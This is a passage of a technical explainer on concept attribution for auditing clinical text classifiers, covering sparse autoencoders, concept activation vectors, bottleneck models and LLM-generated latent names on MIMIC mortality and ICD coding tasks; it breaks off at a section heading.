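# Concept attribution for auditing clinical text classifiers: how predictions are credited to concepts and how far the credit can be trusted

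## What a concept attribution is and why an auditor would want one

A clinical text classifier is a model that reads the notes clinicians write about a patient and predicts something such as a diagnosis code or the probability that the patient dies within 30 days of leaving hospital. Many are neural networks with a hundred million parameters or more, and nobody can tell from the parameters why one patient scored high and another low. Concept attribution is one way to find out. It is applied to a classifier that has already been trained, which researchers call "post-hoc", and it estimates how much each of a set of concepts raised or lowered a given prediction. A concept here is a property that a clinician can name, such as "palliative care", "walks independently" or "section heading". An auditor can use the estimates to check whether the classifier relies on concepts that should affect the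 prediction or on ones that should not, such as "section heading".

### Two tasks and one hospital's notes

Much of the public research on these classifiers uses MIMIC, a series of de-identified databases from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV-Note*, released 331,794 of the hospital's discharge summaries, from 145,915 patients. A discharge summary is a long account of why a patient came in, what happened during the stay and what should happen next. The curators replaced every piece of identifying information with three underscores.

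Yoon, Chen and colleagues, in *LCD Benchmark*, built a mortality task from part of this collection. They kept patients who had spent time in intensive care, left out those who died in hospital or went to a hospice, and linked the rest to Massachusetts death records. That gave 49,832 notes from 39,705 patients. In 1,830 cases, or 3.7%, the patient died within 30 days of discharge. A classifier that always answered "survives" would therefore be right 96% of the time, so researchers report the F1 score instead of accuracy. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged patients who died) and recall (the share of deaths that the classifier flagged). Their best trained model reached an F1 of 28.9%, and GPT-4, with no training on the task, reached 32.4%. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, used the same notes for CAST, a system that combines a mortality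 classifier with concept attributions. Its versions have F1 scores between about 20% and 32% at the usual decision threshold, so an auditor of such a model will have many wrong predictions to explain.

In the easy cases, the discharge summary already records a clinician's own view of the prognosis. Yoon and colleagues looked at the 29 deaths that three quite different models all predicted, and every note mentioned comfort care or an order not to resuscitate or intubate. *CLSGen* (2026), which splits the notes into 34,759 for training, 7,505 for development and 7,568 for testing, therefore slightly overstates the problem when it attributes the difficulty partly to the lack of any direct signal about survival in a discharge summary. The labels are also imperfect, because the state registry loses track of patients who move away. All three models predicted death for 18 patients labelled as survivors.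 Three of those patients had no recorded date of death, and a critical care physician who reviewed their notes thought they were too ill to have lived long.

The other task is assigning codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the system hospitals use to record diagnoses and procedures. A patient's codes and main diagnosis determine the level of reimbursement, as Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Anatomy of Evidence*. The classifier computes a separate probability for each code and assigns every code that passes a threshold. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) counts 47,724 discharge summaries and 8,922 different codes in the older MIMIC-III release. In *This Patient Looks Like That Patient*, van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues (2022) use a harder variant, where the model gets only what was known at admission and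 has to predict the diagnoses at discharge, about 11 per patient out of 1,266.

An auditor can usually check an explanation of a medical code against the passage a human coder would cite to justify it. An explanation of a mortality score can't be checked this way, because no passage in a discharge summary justifies "will die within 30 days" as a passage can justify a code.

### From note to score

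The classifier first splits the note into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A typical note in the mortality dataset has about 4,000 tokens. ClinicalBERT, one of the two language models that CAST is built on, accepts up to 512 at a time, so Mu and Chen feed it overlapping chunks and combine the results.

Inside the model, each token has a vector of numbers at each layer, 768 of them in a model of ClinicalBERT's size. This vector is the token's hidden state. Every layer recomputes it using the hidden states of other tokens in the chunk, so that higher up the vector at the word "wound" depends on the sentence around it as well as on the word. The last part of the network pools the hidden states and turns them into one raw score for each label, the logit. A standard formula converts a logit *s* into a probability:

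p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A logit of 0 means 50%, and a logit of −3.27 means 3.7%, the death rate in the dataset. Adding a fixed amount to the logit multiplies the odds by the same factor, whatever the patient's starting risk. For example, an extra 0.5 takes a patient from 3.7% to 5.9%, or from 50% to 62%. This makes the logit a convenient scale for dividing up credit.

### What highlighted words leave out

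The established way of explaining a text classifier is to give each token a score and highlight the high scorers. Four methods dominate:

- **Attention** uses weights that the network computes anyway when it pools its tokens. *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (2018) applied it to ICD coding, with one set of weights per code, and its snippets earned more "highly informative" ratings than those of the models it was compared with.
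- **LIME** masks random subsets of words in one note, records how the score changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The coefficients are the words' scores.
- **SHAP** borrows the Shapley value from game theory: a word's score is the average change it brings when it joins different subsets of the other words. Wu, Wu and Sun (2024), in *Beyond Label Attention*, consider this too costly for ICD coding, with its thousands of tokens and codes.
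- **Integrated Gradients** moves the input in small steps from an empty baseline to the actual note and adds up how sensitive the prediction is to each token along the way.

All four produce a map of the note that shows where the evidence lies, but an auditor usually needs to know what concept the model drew from it. For example, Wu and colleagues found that the attention weights for the code "postoperative wound infection" picked out the word "and", which makes no sense at face value. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break hidden states into simpler components, and found that one component of the hidden state at "and" corresponded to failure of wound healing. The hidden state contained information from the surrounding text that the highlight could not show.

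Single words and short spans are often the wrong unit for an explanation, because even a sensible-looking highlight can be ambiguous. Van Aken and colleagues point out that "SBP" in a note may stand for systolic blood pressure or for spontaneous bacterial peritonitis, an infection of the abdomen. Highlighting "SBP" doesn't show which meaning raised the score. Human annotations can have a similar problem. Beckh and colleagues found that professional coders, asked to mark the evidence for a history of nicotine dependence, had in one case marked only "in the distant past".

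Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) tested LIME on discharge summaries in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*. They took 467 MIMIC-IV summaries of patients with kidney stones and trained a model to predict whether the stay was longer than the median. For 20 test notes, they deleted LIME's ten top-ranked words one at a time. The first one or two deletions cut the model's confidence sharply, but the effect levelled off after three or four, so most of the ten words mattered little to the prediction. Underscores, numbers, "no", "and" and "Your" were among the most frequent words in LIME's lists. Words like "cystoscopy" and "ureteral" became prominent only after the researchers filtered out such uninformative terms.

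For their last demonstration, Miok and colleagues wrote a short artificial note about a woman with chest pain and had LIME make 500 masked copies. The model gave 86 of them (17.2%) a probability above 0.75 for a long stay, including some that no clinician could make sense of. LIME builds its explanation from the model's predictions on text like this. The demonstration is weaker than it looks, because the model was trained only on kidney-stone patients and the paper gives no score for the original note. The small sample also limits what the counts can establish about other classifiers.

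MIMIC-IV replaces names and other identifiers with three underscores, and the model may have been using the underscores that LIME highlighted. Miok and colleagues instead attribute the highlighting to a weakness of LIME, which in their view favours tokens that are frequent or prominently placed. An auditor cannot tell from a list of highlighted tokens which explanation is correct.

### Shortcuts

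A model that uses such marks has learned a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the data at hand without reflecting the patient's condition. Mu and Chen list templates, section headers, separators and boilerplate as possible shortcuts. They suggest that a separator could predict death because it reflects the density and structure of the documentation. If complicated stays produce longer notes with more sections, line breaks and list markers carry some information about how ill the patient was.

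Ordinary testing will not expose this, because the training and test notes come from the same hospital and share its templates. A shortcut that works on one set also works on the other and raises the test score. It can fail when the hospital changes its software or another hospital adopts the model. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026) suggests that removing site-specific artifacts may make clinical models more robust, but leaves to future work whether models trained on the cleaned notes transfer better between sites.

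Token-level methods can catch a shortcut when the shortcut is a word. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, applied SHAP to a model that predicts hospital discharge and found that it relied on discharge-related words, which can reveal the outcome even in notes written beforehand. After they masked those words and retrained the model, its predictions were more cautious and better calibrated (its probabilities were closer to the observed frequencies), but its ability to rank patients did not consistently improve. Highlighting words was enough for a useful audit here because a person can see why the model should not rely on "discharge".

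Other shortcuts are harder to see. *Behind the [MASK]* (Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde, 2026) examined a model that detects dementia from speech transcripts with 83% accuracy. The tokens that Integrated Gradients ranked highest were mostly vocabulary from the speaking task, discourse markers and transcription artifacts. That looks like a shortcut, yet masking the top tokens barely changed the predicted probability of dementia or moved it in the wrong direction. A simple classifier trained on a single hidden state, at the position where the model fills in the diagnosis, recovered the diagnosis fairly well. The test set had only 48 transcripts, but the result gives a reason to look for the evidence in the hidden states instead of in the words.

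An auditor also has to check that a suspected shortcut occurs in the notes in question. In CAST, Mu and Chen suppress artifacts that include the bracketed tags MIMIC-III uses to replace names and dates. Part of the text for their sparse autoencoders came from MIMIC-III, but the mortality classifier was trained on MIMIC-IV notes, which use underscores instead, so it is very unlikely to have depended on the tags.

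### From words to concepts

A concept attribution is a signed number that measures how much one concept raised or lowered one prediction. In CAST it approximates the difference between the original logit and the logit after removing the concept's contribution from the hidden states. A positive number means that the concept raised the predicted risk of death. Mu and Chen report averages of +0.18 for palliative care and −0.29 for the ability to walk independently, each taken over the test notes in which the concept occurs. These averages correspond to an increase of about a fifth and a decrease of about a quarter in the predicted odds of death.

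Explaining a prediction by concepts instead of words has two advantages. One concept can cover different wordings scattered across a note, so "ambulatory" and "independent" count once, as mobility, instead of appearing as separate items on a list. One word can also contribute to different concepts in different contexts, which is necessary for words like "SBP" and "and". Both advantages depend on the concept's name describing it accurately.

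They also depend on the number being true of the model, a property that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call faithfulness and distinguish from plausibility. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, quote their definition of faithfulness as "the accurate representation of the causal chain of decision-making processes in a ...". Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Rizzo and colleagues argue that explanations in biomedicine must be faithful, and that plausibility is important but not essential.

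In ICD coding, the text a model attends to can differ widely from the evidence a medical professional would cite. For *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) had medical professionals mark the evidence for each code in 150 discharge summaries. They compared these marks with the attention highlights of PLM-ICD, a coding model, and with passages that a separate language model, Gemini 2 Flash, selected to justify the code. Gemini's passages matched the human marks with an F1 of 37.3%, compared with 8.8% for the attention highlights. This comparison puts attention at a disadvantage, because it had to select 200 tokens where the annotators had marked roughly 13 per code. With 50 tokens and only the 50 most common codes, the gap was smaller but still wide, at 31.4% for Gemini and 12.0% for attention.

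So Gemini's explanations are far more plausible, but Gemini had no access to PLM-ICD's internals. Its passages show why a code suits a note and are no evidence of why PLM-ICD assigned it. The unconvincing attention highlights are better evidence of that. When Li and colleagues deleted everything except the 200 most attended tokens, 11–16% of the text, PLM-ICD's precision fell by only 10% on the common codes and 25% on the full set.

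Concept attributions carry the same risk, perhaps a greater one, because they have clinical names. A list headed by "metastatic disease" and "acute kidney failure" will persuade almost any doctor, even if the numbers beside the names are random. An auditor's most valuable finding may well be an implausible one, such as a large and faithful score for "line break".

An auditor has three questions about a classifier. The first is what drove a particular decision. A clinician deciding whether to discuss palliative care with a flagged patient needs the attributions for that patient's note, not an average over other patients. The second is what drives the model's decisions in general. Answering it requires summing attributions over many notes and taking care over what the sum hides. Mu and Chen propose CAST's scores for both purposes.

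The remaining question, whether the model uses something it should not, is the hardest to answer. One large, faithful score for a template is enough to show that it does, but ruling this out takes much more evidence because a ranking can contain only the concepts that a person or an algorithm listed beforehand.

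## Choosing the concepts to be scored

The list of concepts can come from a medical vocabulary, from labelled examples, or from patterns in the model's hidden states. Each source leaves out some concepts. A vocabulary of diseases and symptoms, for example, has no entry for "line break", so an audit that takes its concepts only from that vocabulary can't credit a prediction to line breaks.

### Terms from a medical vocabulary

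The simplest method is to search each note for clinical terms. Standard vocabularies such as SNOMED CT list the synonyms of a term under one identifier, so "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" count as the same concept. The search must also handle negation, because discharge summaries mention many findings that the patient did not have.

In *SHIFAMIND*, Sved and Lu (2026) built a small vocabulary for a model that assigns 50 common ICD codes. They chose terms so that every code had at least one, and kept the 160 that occurred in at least 1% of a sample of 10,000 notes. NegEx, a rule-based program, then excluded mentions negated by words such as "no", "denies" or "without". The average note contained about 25 of the 160 terms.

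Concepts taken from a vocabulary already have names, and anyone can check a match against the note. The terms can still be ambiguous. Sved and Lu's list includes "chest", "weight", "elevated" and "altered", which mean little without context.

A match also shows only that a term appears in the note, not that the classifier uses it. To test that, the auditor has to change the text and run the classifier again. Sved and Lu masked the terms most strongly correlated with a diagnosis in 917 cases where the model had predicted that diagnosis correctly. The predicted probability of the diagnosis fell by 0.134 on average, while the probabilities of the patient's other diagnoses fell by only 0.020. This test would work on any classifier, but it covers only what is on the list, and this list has no templates or section headings.

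### Directions learned from labelled examples

An auditor who already suspects a particular concept can look for it inside the model. Kim and colleagues introduced the best-known method, the concept activation vector, in 2018. The auditor collects some texts that contain the concept and some that do not, runs both sets through the classifier, and records the hidden states at one layer. A simple linear classifier then learns to tell the two sets of hidden states apart. It gives each hidden state *h* a score

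score = w · h + b

and adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until texts with the concept score high and the others low. The concept activation vector is *w* scaled to length 1. It points from "concept absent" towards "concept present", and the auditor can measure how the logit changes as the hidden state moves in that direction.

Mincu and colleagues adapted the method to electronic health records in 2021. They extended it to time series so that it could explain recurrent networks that predict adverse outcomes, and tested it on a public intensive-care benchmark and on synthetic data. Their inputs were structured records, so an auditor applying the method to a classifier of notes would need example passages instead.

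The method suits shortcuts well because the auditor can make the examples. For instance, removing the section headings from copies of 200 notes would give two sets that differ in little else. Clinical concepts are harder to isolate. Notes that mention palliative care also tend to describe sicker patients and may be longer, and the linear classifier will use any difference that helps separate the two sets. The resulting direction may therefore represent long notes about very ill patients as much as palliative care.

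A more basic objection is that a model can hold information without using it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear classifier can detect a concept perfectly in the hidden states of a model whose predictions ignore that concept. It also cites work in which such classifiers recovered linguistic information from randomised hidden states. *Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) makes the same objection to concept activation vectors. The objection also applies to the dementia study described earlier, because recovering the diagnosis from a hidden state doesn't show that the model used that information to reach its answer.

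After finding a concept's direction, the auditor still has to measure how that direction affects the prediction. The method can test only concepts that somebody thought of.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds concepts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs neither a vocabulary nor labels. It is based on the idea that a model has to represent far more concepts than the 768 numbers in a hidden state. The usual explanation of how the model does this, which Wu and colleagues adopt, is that it stores each concept as a combination of numbers, so any single number takes part in many unrelated concepts and means little by itself. An SAE is meant to recover these combinations.

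It has two parts. The encoder turns a hidden state *h* into a much longer list of activations *z*, one for each latent:

z = ReLU(W_enc (h − b_dec) + b_enc)

Here W_enc is a matrix of learned weights, b_enc and b_dec are learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the hidden state from the activations:

ĥ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each *d* is a decoder direction, the vector of 768 numbers that its latent adds to the hidden state. If latent 2 stands for palliative care, z₂ measures how strongly palliative care is present at this token, and d₂ is how the model represents it.

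Training adjusts the weights to minimise the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between *h* and *ĥ*. Minimising this loss alone would let the SAE spread every hidden state over thousands of latents, none of them meaningful, so a sparsity rule limits how many can be active at once.

The oldest rule, L1, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

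A larger λ leaves fewer latents active. The penalty also shrinks the activations that remain, so an L1 SAE tends to underestimate how strongly a concept is present. TopK avoids this by keeping the K largest activations and setting the rest to zero, but it gives every token the same number of latents, so a comma gets as many as "metastatic". BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so one token can use more latents than another. Matryoshka SAEs divide the dictionary into groups of latents. A small first group has to reconstruct the hidden state alone, then together with a second group, and so on. This encourages the first group to learn broad concepts and the later ones to learn details.

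None of these SAEs reconstructs the hidden state perfectly. The part that is missing is the residual:

r = h − ĥ

Anything left in the residual has no latent and so gets no score. Even a small residual can matter. When Wu and colleagues replaced the hidden states of an ICD coding model with reconstructions from an L1 SAE, the model's F1 score fell only from 0.262 to 0.258. This small overall drop doesn't rule out a large effect on a few codes or patients.

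### CAST's dictionaries

Mu and Chen trained TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on both of their language models, ClinicalBERT and Clinical-Longformer, which accepts up to 4,096 tokens. Their main experiments use layer 8, in the middle of the network, and layer 11, near the top. They trained each SAE on about 410 million tokens from 200,000 notes, 120,000 from MIMIC-III and 80,000 from MIMIC-IV.

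The standard dictionary has 8,192 latents, almost eleven for each dimension of the hidden state, and 64 of them are active at each token. The Matryoshka version has groups of 512, 2,048 and 8,192 latents. Mu and Chen give its total as 10,752, the sum of the three, so it is about 30% larger than the other dictionaries. Comparisons between Matryoshka and the other types therefore mix the effect of the design with the effect of size.

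Only 64 of the 8,192 latents, less than 1%, are active for any one token, but a discharge summary has thousands of tokens. Mu and Chen added up the activations over whole notes for one of their comparison methods and found that the totals saturated. They had to adjust the method for SAEs where more than 95% of the totals were non-zero, which means that nearly every latent was active somewhere in a typical note. An auditor therefore can't conclude that a patient's note is about a concept just because the concept's latent was active at some point.

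The order of training also matters. Mu and Chen trained the SAEs on the language models before training the models to predict mortality. They then froze every layer up to the SAE and trained only the layers above it, so the SAE receives the same kind of hidden states in the finished classifier as it did in training. If they had trained the lower layers too, the SAE's dictionary might not have fitted the new hidden states. An auditor who wants to apply an SAE to someone else's classifier has to train one on that classifier's hidden states or check that an existing SAE reconstructs them well.

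The evidence for choosing layer 11 over layer 8 is weak, although Mu and Chen conclude that layer 11 has richer clinical content. In ClinicalBERT, they could link nearly 58% of latents to an ICD code at layer 11, about two percentage points more than at layer 8. In Clinical-Longformer, the share was slightly higher at layer 11 with the TopK SAE and slightly lower with the other two SAEs.

### The stop-word experiment

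The hidden state at the word "and" that contained "failure of wound healing" was one case in a larger experiment by Wu and colleagues. They wanted to know how often an SAE could explain why attention had highlighted a word with no medical meaning, so they trained one with 6,144 latents on the last layer of PLM-ICD.

First they removed each active latent's contribution from the hidden states and listed, for each latent, the ten ICD codes that lost the most probability. They then collected 12,891 stop words, such as "and", that attention had marked as highly relevant to some code. For each stop word, they looked up the most active latents and counted a success if the code appeared on any of those latents' lists.

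The L1 SAE succeeded for 91% of the stop words, compared with 37% for a random encoder, which projects the hidden state onto random directions. The gap shows that the hidden states at these words contain information about the code, and that the SAE separates it better than random directions do.

The test probably overstates the SAE's advantage, though. Wu and colleagues also treated each of the 768 numbers in the hidden state as a latent, with no training, and this succeeded for 61%. The test also favours large dictionaries. It counts a latent as "most active" if it is in the top 3.5% for the word, which allows up to 215 of the SAE's latents but only about 27 of the 768 numbers. Each extra latent adds a list of ten codes, and so another chance of success.

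The latents were also not much easier to understand than random directions. Two medical experts tried to pick the odd one out from sets of five snippets, four that strongly activated a latent or random direction and one that did not. They succeeded for 49% of the L1 latents and 44% of the random directions, compared with 20% expected from guessing. With about 100 sets for each method, the five-point gap could easily be due to chance.

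*DILA* (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2024) reports a clearer result for a dictionary that was later trained jointly with the ICD coder. The experts picked out the snippet that didn't belong for 67% and 69% of its latents, compared with 43% and 42% for the dimensions of an ordinary attention layer. About a third of the latents still had no theme that a doctor could recognise.

### Why a dictionary is a choice

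It is tempting to read an SAE's latents as the list of concepts that the model really uses. Several findings speak against this.

A larger dictionary tends to split a broad concept into narrower ones, so "infection" may become "wound infection", "urinary infection" and "sepsis". In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask and colleagues moved latents from a large sparse autoencoder (SAE) into a smaller one. Some of them added information that the smaller one had missed, so a small dictionary is incomplete. The latents of a large dictionary are not basic units either. When the researchers trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, it split a latent for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

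In CAST, one concept seems to be split between two latents. Mu and Chen list one latent for "gait/mobility status" and another for "independent ambulation", both with the example text "activity status: ambulatory - independent". They assign the first latent to the TopK SAE in one list and to the BatchTopK SAE in another, but either way one dictionary has two latents for this line. Each latent has its own negative score. Ranking latents individually will then understate how much the classifier relies on mobility, so an auditor should add up the scores of latents that respond to the same text.

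A related problem is absorption, where a specific latent replaces a general one on some inputs. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for cancer and another for metastatic melanoma. Because the sparsity rule favours using fewer latents, the melanoma latent may come to include the cancer direction, and the cancer latent then does not activate on melanoma notes. Judging by the cancer latent's score, cancer would seem to have played no part in those predictions.

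The dictionary an SAE learns also depends on its random initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in these weights. With about 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B, a general language model, only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. The pattern held in three language models and with several kinds of SAE. TopK SAEs were less stable than L1 SAEs, even at the same level of sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up the hidden states in a useful way but does not give a complete or universal list of the model's features.

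Later work makes this less alarming. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated for each latent the probability that a similar one would appear in another training run. The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones had little effect individually, but groups of them covered the same region of the hidden states in every run, although runs with different seeds divided that region up differently.

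Two dictionaries can represent the same hidden state but credit different concepts. Suppose that part of a hidden state lies three steps east and one step north of the origin, and that each step east raises the logit by 0.2 while each step north lowers it by 0.2. A dictionary with an "east" and a "north" latent gives them scores of +0.6 and −0.2. Another dictionary has a "north-east" latent, whose steps go one east and one north, and a "south-east" latent, whose steps go one east and one south. Two steps north-east and one south-east reach the same point, so these latents score 0 and +0.4. Both pairs of scores are correct for their dictionaries and add up to +0.4, but they differ on which concept mattered.

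Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents respond mostly to rare surface patterns in the text. This is a concern for auditors because many of the artifacts they look for are surface patterns. One of CAST's artifact latents responds to semicolons between list items, and another to notations like "(x) yes". Dictionaries trained with other seeds may not have these latents, even if the classifier relies on the patterns.

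Mu and Chen report results for only one random seed. Mobility is among the strongest risk-lowering concepts with all three types of SAE, which is some evidence of stability. The risk-raising concepts they highlight are less consistent, as each is listed for only one type: palliative care for BatchTopK, worsening lung disease and acute kidney failure for TopK, and metastatic disease for Matryoshka. The SAEs may be unstable, or the classifiers may use different concepts, since each SAE has its own fine-tuned classifier. Training several SAEs with different seeds on one classifier would separate these explanations.

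The classifier's accuracy doesn't help in choosing between dictionaries. Mu and Chen also tried 4,096 and 16,384 latents, and 32 and 128 active latents per token. The probability that the classifier ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor stayed between 0.850 and 0.858. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes a similar point in its subtitle, that functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features. Madsen and colleagues cite a more troubling result from 2026, in which random SAEs matched fully trained ones on some standard tests.

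Finally, a dictionary can lack a concept. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some latents never activate and that some of the model's concepts have no latent. When they set each latent to a very high value, only 928 of the 6,144 switched on any ICD code, but together those 928 switched on 3,449 codes. These latents are therefore broader than individual codes, and many diagnoses have no latent of their own.

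An auditor can reduce these risks by combining sources. An SAE can reveal shortcuts that nobody suspected, and comparing its dictionary with a medical vocabulary shows which important clinical concepts it lacks. The auditor can then train concept activation vectors for those concepts and for any suspected artifacts that the SAE has not isolated.

### Models with concepts built in

Another option is to build the concepts into the classifier, so that nobody has to look for them afterwards. Koh and colleagues proposed the standard design, the concept bottleneck model, in 2020. The model first gives each concept on a fixed list a score *c* between 0 and 1, and then predicts the label from these scores alone. With a linear final step, the logit is

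s = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + …

Each concept's contribution is its weight times its score. The contributions and the constant *b* add up exactly to the logit, so the auditor doesn't need to approximate anything.

Predicting codes only from concept scores can greatly reduce accuracy. Sved and Lu trained a strict bottleneck with their 160 concepts, and its average F1 over the 50 codes was 0.164, compared with 0.711 for an attention model without a bottleneck. The fixed decision threshold of 0.5 may have hurt the bottleneck model, but the model also ranked patients much worse, and ranking doesn't depend on the threshold. Compressing a discharge summary into 160 numbers seems to discard much of the information needed to predict the codes.

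Sved and Lu's own model, SHIFAMIND, reaches an F1 of 0.712 by giving up the strict bottleneck. It has an internal component for each concept, but it averages their outputs into a single vector of 768 numbers and predicts the codes from that. The concept scores it shows clinicians come from a separate part of the network, which plays no role in predicting the codes. A clinician could therefore see a sepsis score of 0.9 beside a code the model assigned for other reasons. Sved and Lu caution that the internal components may not correspond to the concepts they started from. Replacing the concept component with a general summary of the note lowered the F1 only to 0.689, so most of the accuracy does not depend on it.

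*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) puts an SAE inside an image classifier and passes only its reconstruction to the later layers. The residual never reaches the output, so no part of the prediction can bypass the latents. The later layers are designed to act on any given image as a single matrix, so the latents' contributions add up to the logit. A contribution is still not the same as the effect of removing the concept, because removing it would also change the matrix, which depends on the image. The latents also have no names until someone examines them. The concepts in Ranjbar and colleagues' adapters are on the path to the prediction too, but they also start without names because they are learned from the task without concept labels.

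The largest model of this kind is Steerling-8B, a general-purpose language model that Madsen and colleagues built at Guide Labs. They labelled its training text using a library of more than 33,000 named concepts. Just before the output step, the model represents its hidden state as a sum of named concepts, a much larger set of unnamed ones, and a residual. Because the output step is linear, the logit splits exactly into the same three parts.

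The parts add up exactly because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave over, so they would add up even if the concepts were useless. An ordinary SAE placed just before a linear output also gives an exact sum. CAST does not, because at least one layer and two pooling steps lie between the SAE and the logit.

The share of the prediction that comes from named concepts matters more. Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 87.6% of the size of Steerling-8B's logits, but this figure includes unnamed concepts, so the named ones' share could be much lower. When an unnamed concept makes a large contribution, the auditor can see how large it is but not what the concept refers to.

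A concept's name can be misleading when its score also carries other information, a problem called concept leakage. The score can take any value between 0 and 1, and training favors scores that carry any information useful for the prediction. For example, the score for "palliative care" might also rise with the length of the note if length helps to predict death. The concept's contribution to the prediction would still be calculated correctly, but the name would describe only part of what produced it. In Madsen and colleagues' example, a "sports" concept also carries information about gender.

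Designers can limit leakage by training the concept scores separately from the final prediction, as Koh and colleagues did. Steerling-8B separates the two only partly. Early in training, its output step receives the labelled concepts, which are gradually replaced by the model's own estimates. This reduces the training pressure towards leakage but does not remove it.

All these designs require training a new model. If a hospital already uses a classifier, a bottleneck version would be a different model, and its exact contributions would not explain the original's decisions. CAST also changes the model during training, but Mu and Chen fixed the SAE and the layers below it before training on mortality. This avoids one cause of leakage, because training on the mortality labels could not add extra information to the latents. A latent may still respond to more than its name suggests, because latents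 are named separately, after the SAE is trained.

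## Naming learned concepts and checking the names

A sparse autoencoder numbers its latents but does not name them, so an auditor can't use a score for "latent 6730" without knowing what that latent responds to. CAST's standard dictionaries have 8,192 latents each, too many for a person to read examples of every one, so Mu and Chen have a language model write the names. CAST also uses these names to decide which latents to suppress while training the classifier, so a wrong name can do harm before anyone looks at an attribution.

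### How CAST names a latent

For each latent, Mu and Chen collect the ten tokens at which it is most active, along with the surrounding text. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small language model from Google, describes the concept in one or two sentences based on these ten contexts. It also assigns the concept to one of seven categories (clinical, formatting artifact, de-identification artifact, temporal, demographic, structural marker or other) and labels it as related or unrelated to death within 30 days.

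Gemini then proposes five formal medical terms, and a program uses them to search ICD-10-CM, the American version of the diagnosis codes. Gemini can attach only codes that the search returned. This rules out invented codes, but a real code can still be wrong. ICD codes mostly stand for disorders, so a search for a healthy finding can return its opposite. For example, one latent that Gemini described as independent ambulation carries the code M62.3, which means immobility syndrome.

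The published prompt requires Gemini to provide search terms for every latent, including those that detect formatting. For formatting latents, Gemini must use "the most relevant medical context visible in the examples". A latent for line breaks can therefore get a diagnosis code from an illness mentioned nearby. Mu and Chen link 48% to 58% of latents to a code, depending on the configuration, but some of those latents may be unrelated to any diagnosis.

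The "mortality-related" label is also easy to misread, because it records only whether Gemini classed a concept as related to dying. It can't show what the classifier uses, since the SAEs predate the mortality training and Gemini was given only text. Gemini applied the label to between 71% and 80% of latents. The prompt states that the model predicts 30-day mortality, and almost anything in an intensive-care patient's notes can be connected to that.

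### What agreement between runs measures

Mu and Chen ran the procedure three times for each latent. They suppress a latent only if all three runs called it a formatting or de-identification artifact and none called it mortality-related. To measure how well the runs agreed, they used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs of runs that agree. Pₑ is the share that would agree if the runs assigned the same proportions of labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

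The correction matters because artifacts are uncommon. For the TopK SAE on layer 11 of ClinicalBERT, all three runs agreed on whether a latent was an artifact for 93.3% of latents, which makes P about 0.96. The published figures imply that about 13% of the labels were "artifact". Random labels in that proportion would agree 77% of the time, so kappa is 0.81.

Across all twelve combinations of language model, SAE type and layer, the results were:

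| Label | Fleiss' kappa | All three runs agree |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality-related | 0.707–0.749 | 82.6–87.7% |
| Artifact | 0.749–0.806 | 87.9–93.3% |

Agreement looks weaker for the latents that matter most here, those that at least one run labeled an artifact. Only 44–51% of them met the rule for suppression. The high overall agreement comes largely from latents that no run labeled an artifact. The strict rule makes CAST less likely to suppress a clinical concept by mistake, but it leaves about half of the suspected artifacts in place.

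These figures show that the procedure is repeatable, but not that the labels are correct, because all three runs used the same model, prompt and ten contexts. If Gemini tends to assign medical meaning to templates, it will probably do so in every run. Kappa also covers only the two yes-or-no labels, and Mu and Chen give no agreement figure for the descriptions or the codes, which are what an auditor reads.

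Comparing descriptions from several models is a useful but incomplete check. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for checking the descriptions of 16,384 latents from a general-purpose language model. Three models from different companies describe each latent, and the tool uses agreement between them as a sign of reliability. Kim and colleagues warn that the models may agree because they share biases, so they also have people inspect a selection of latents.

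They sort the failures by cause. Some occur because the description misses a surface pattern in the text or the context that the examples share. Others occur because the SAE has a latent that responds to unrelated things or two latents that split one concept arbitrarily, and a better description can't fix these.

At least one description in CAST seems to miss a surface pattern. Gemini described one latent as the presence or absence of major surgical or invasive procedures, but the published example is "major surgical or invasive procedure :", a standard heading in MIMIC discharge summaries.

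### How names depend on the text

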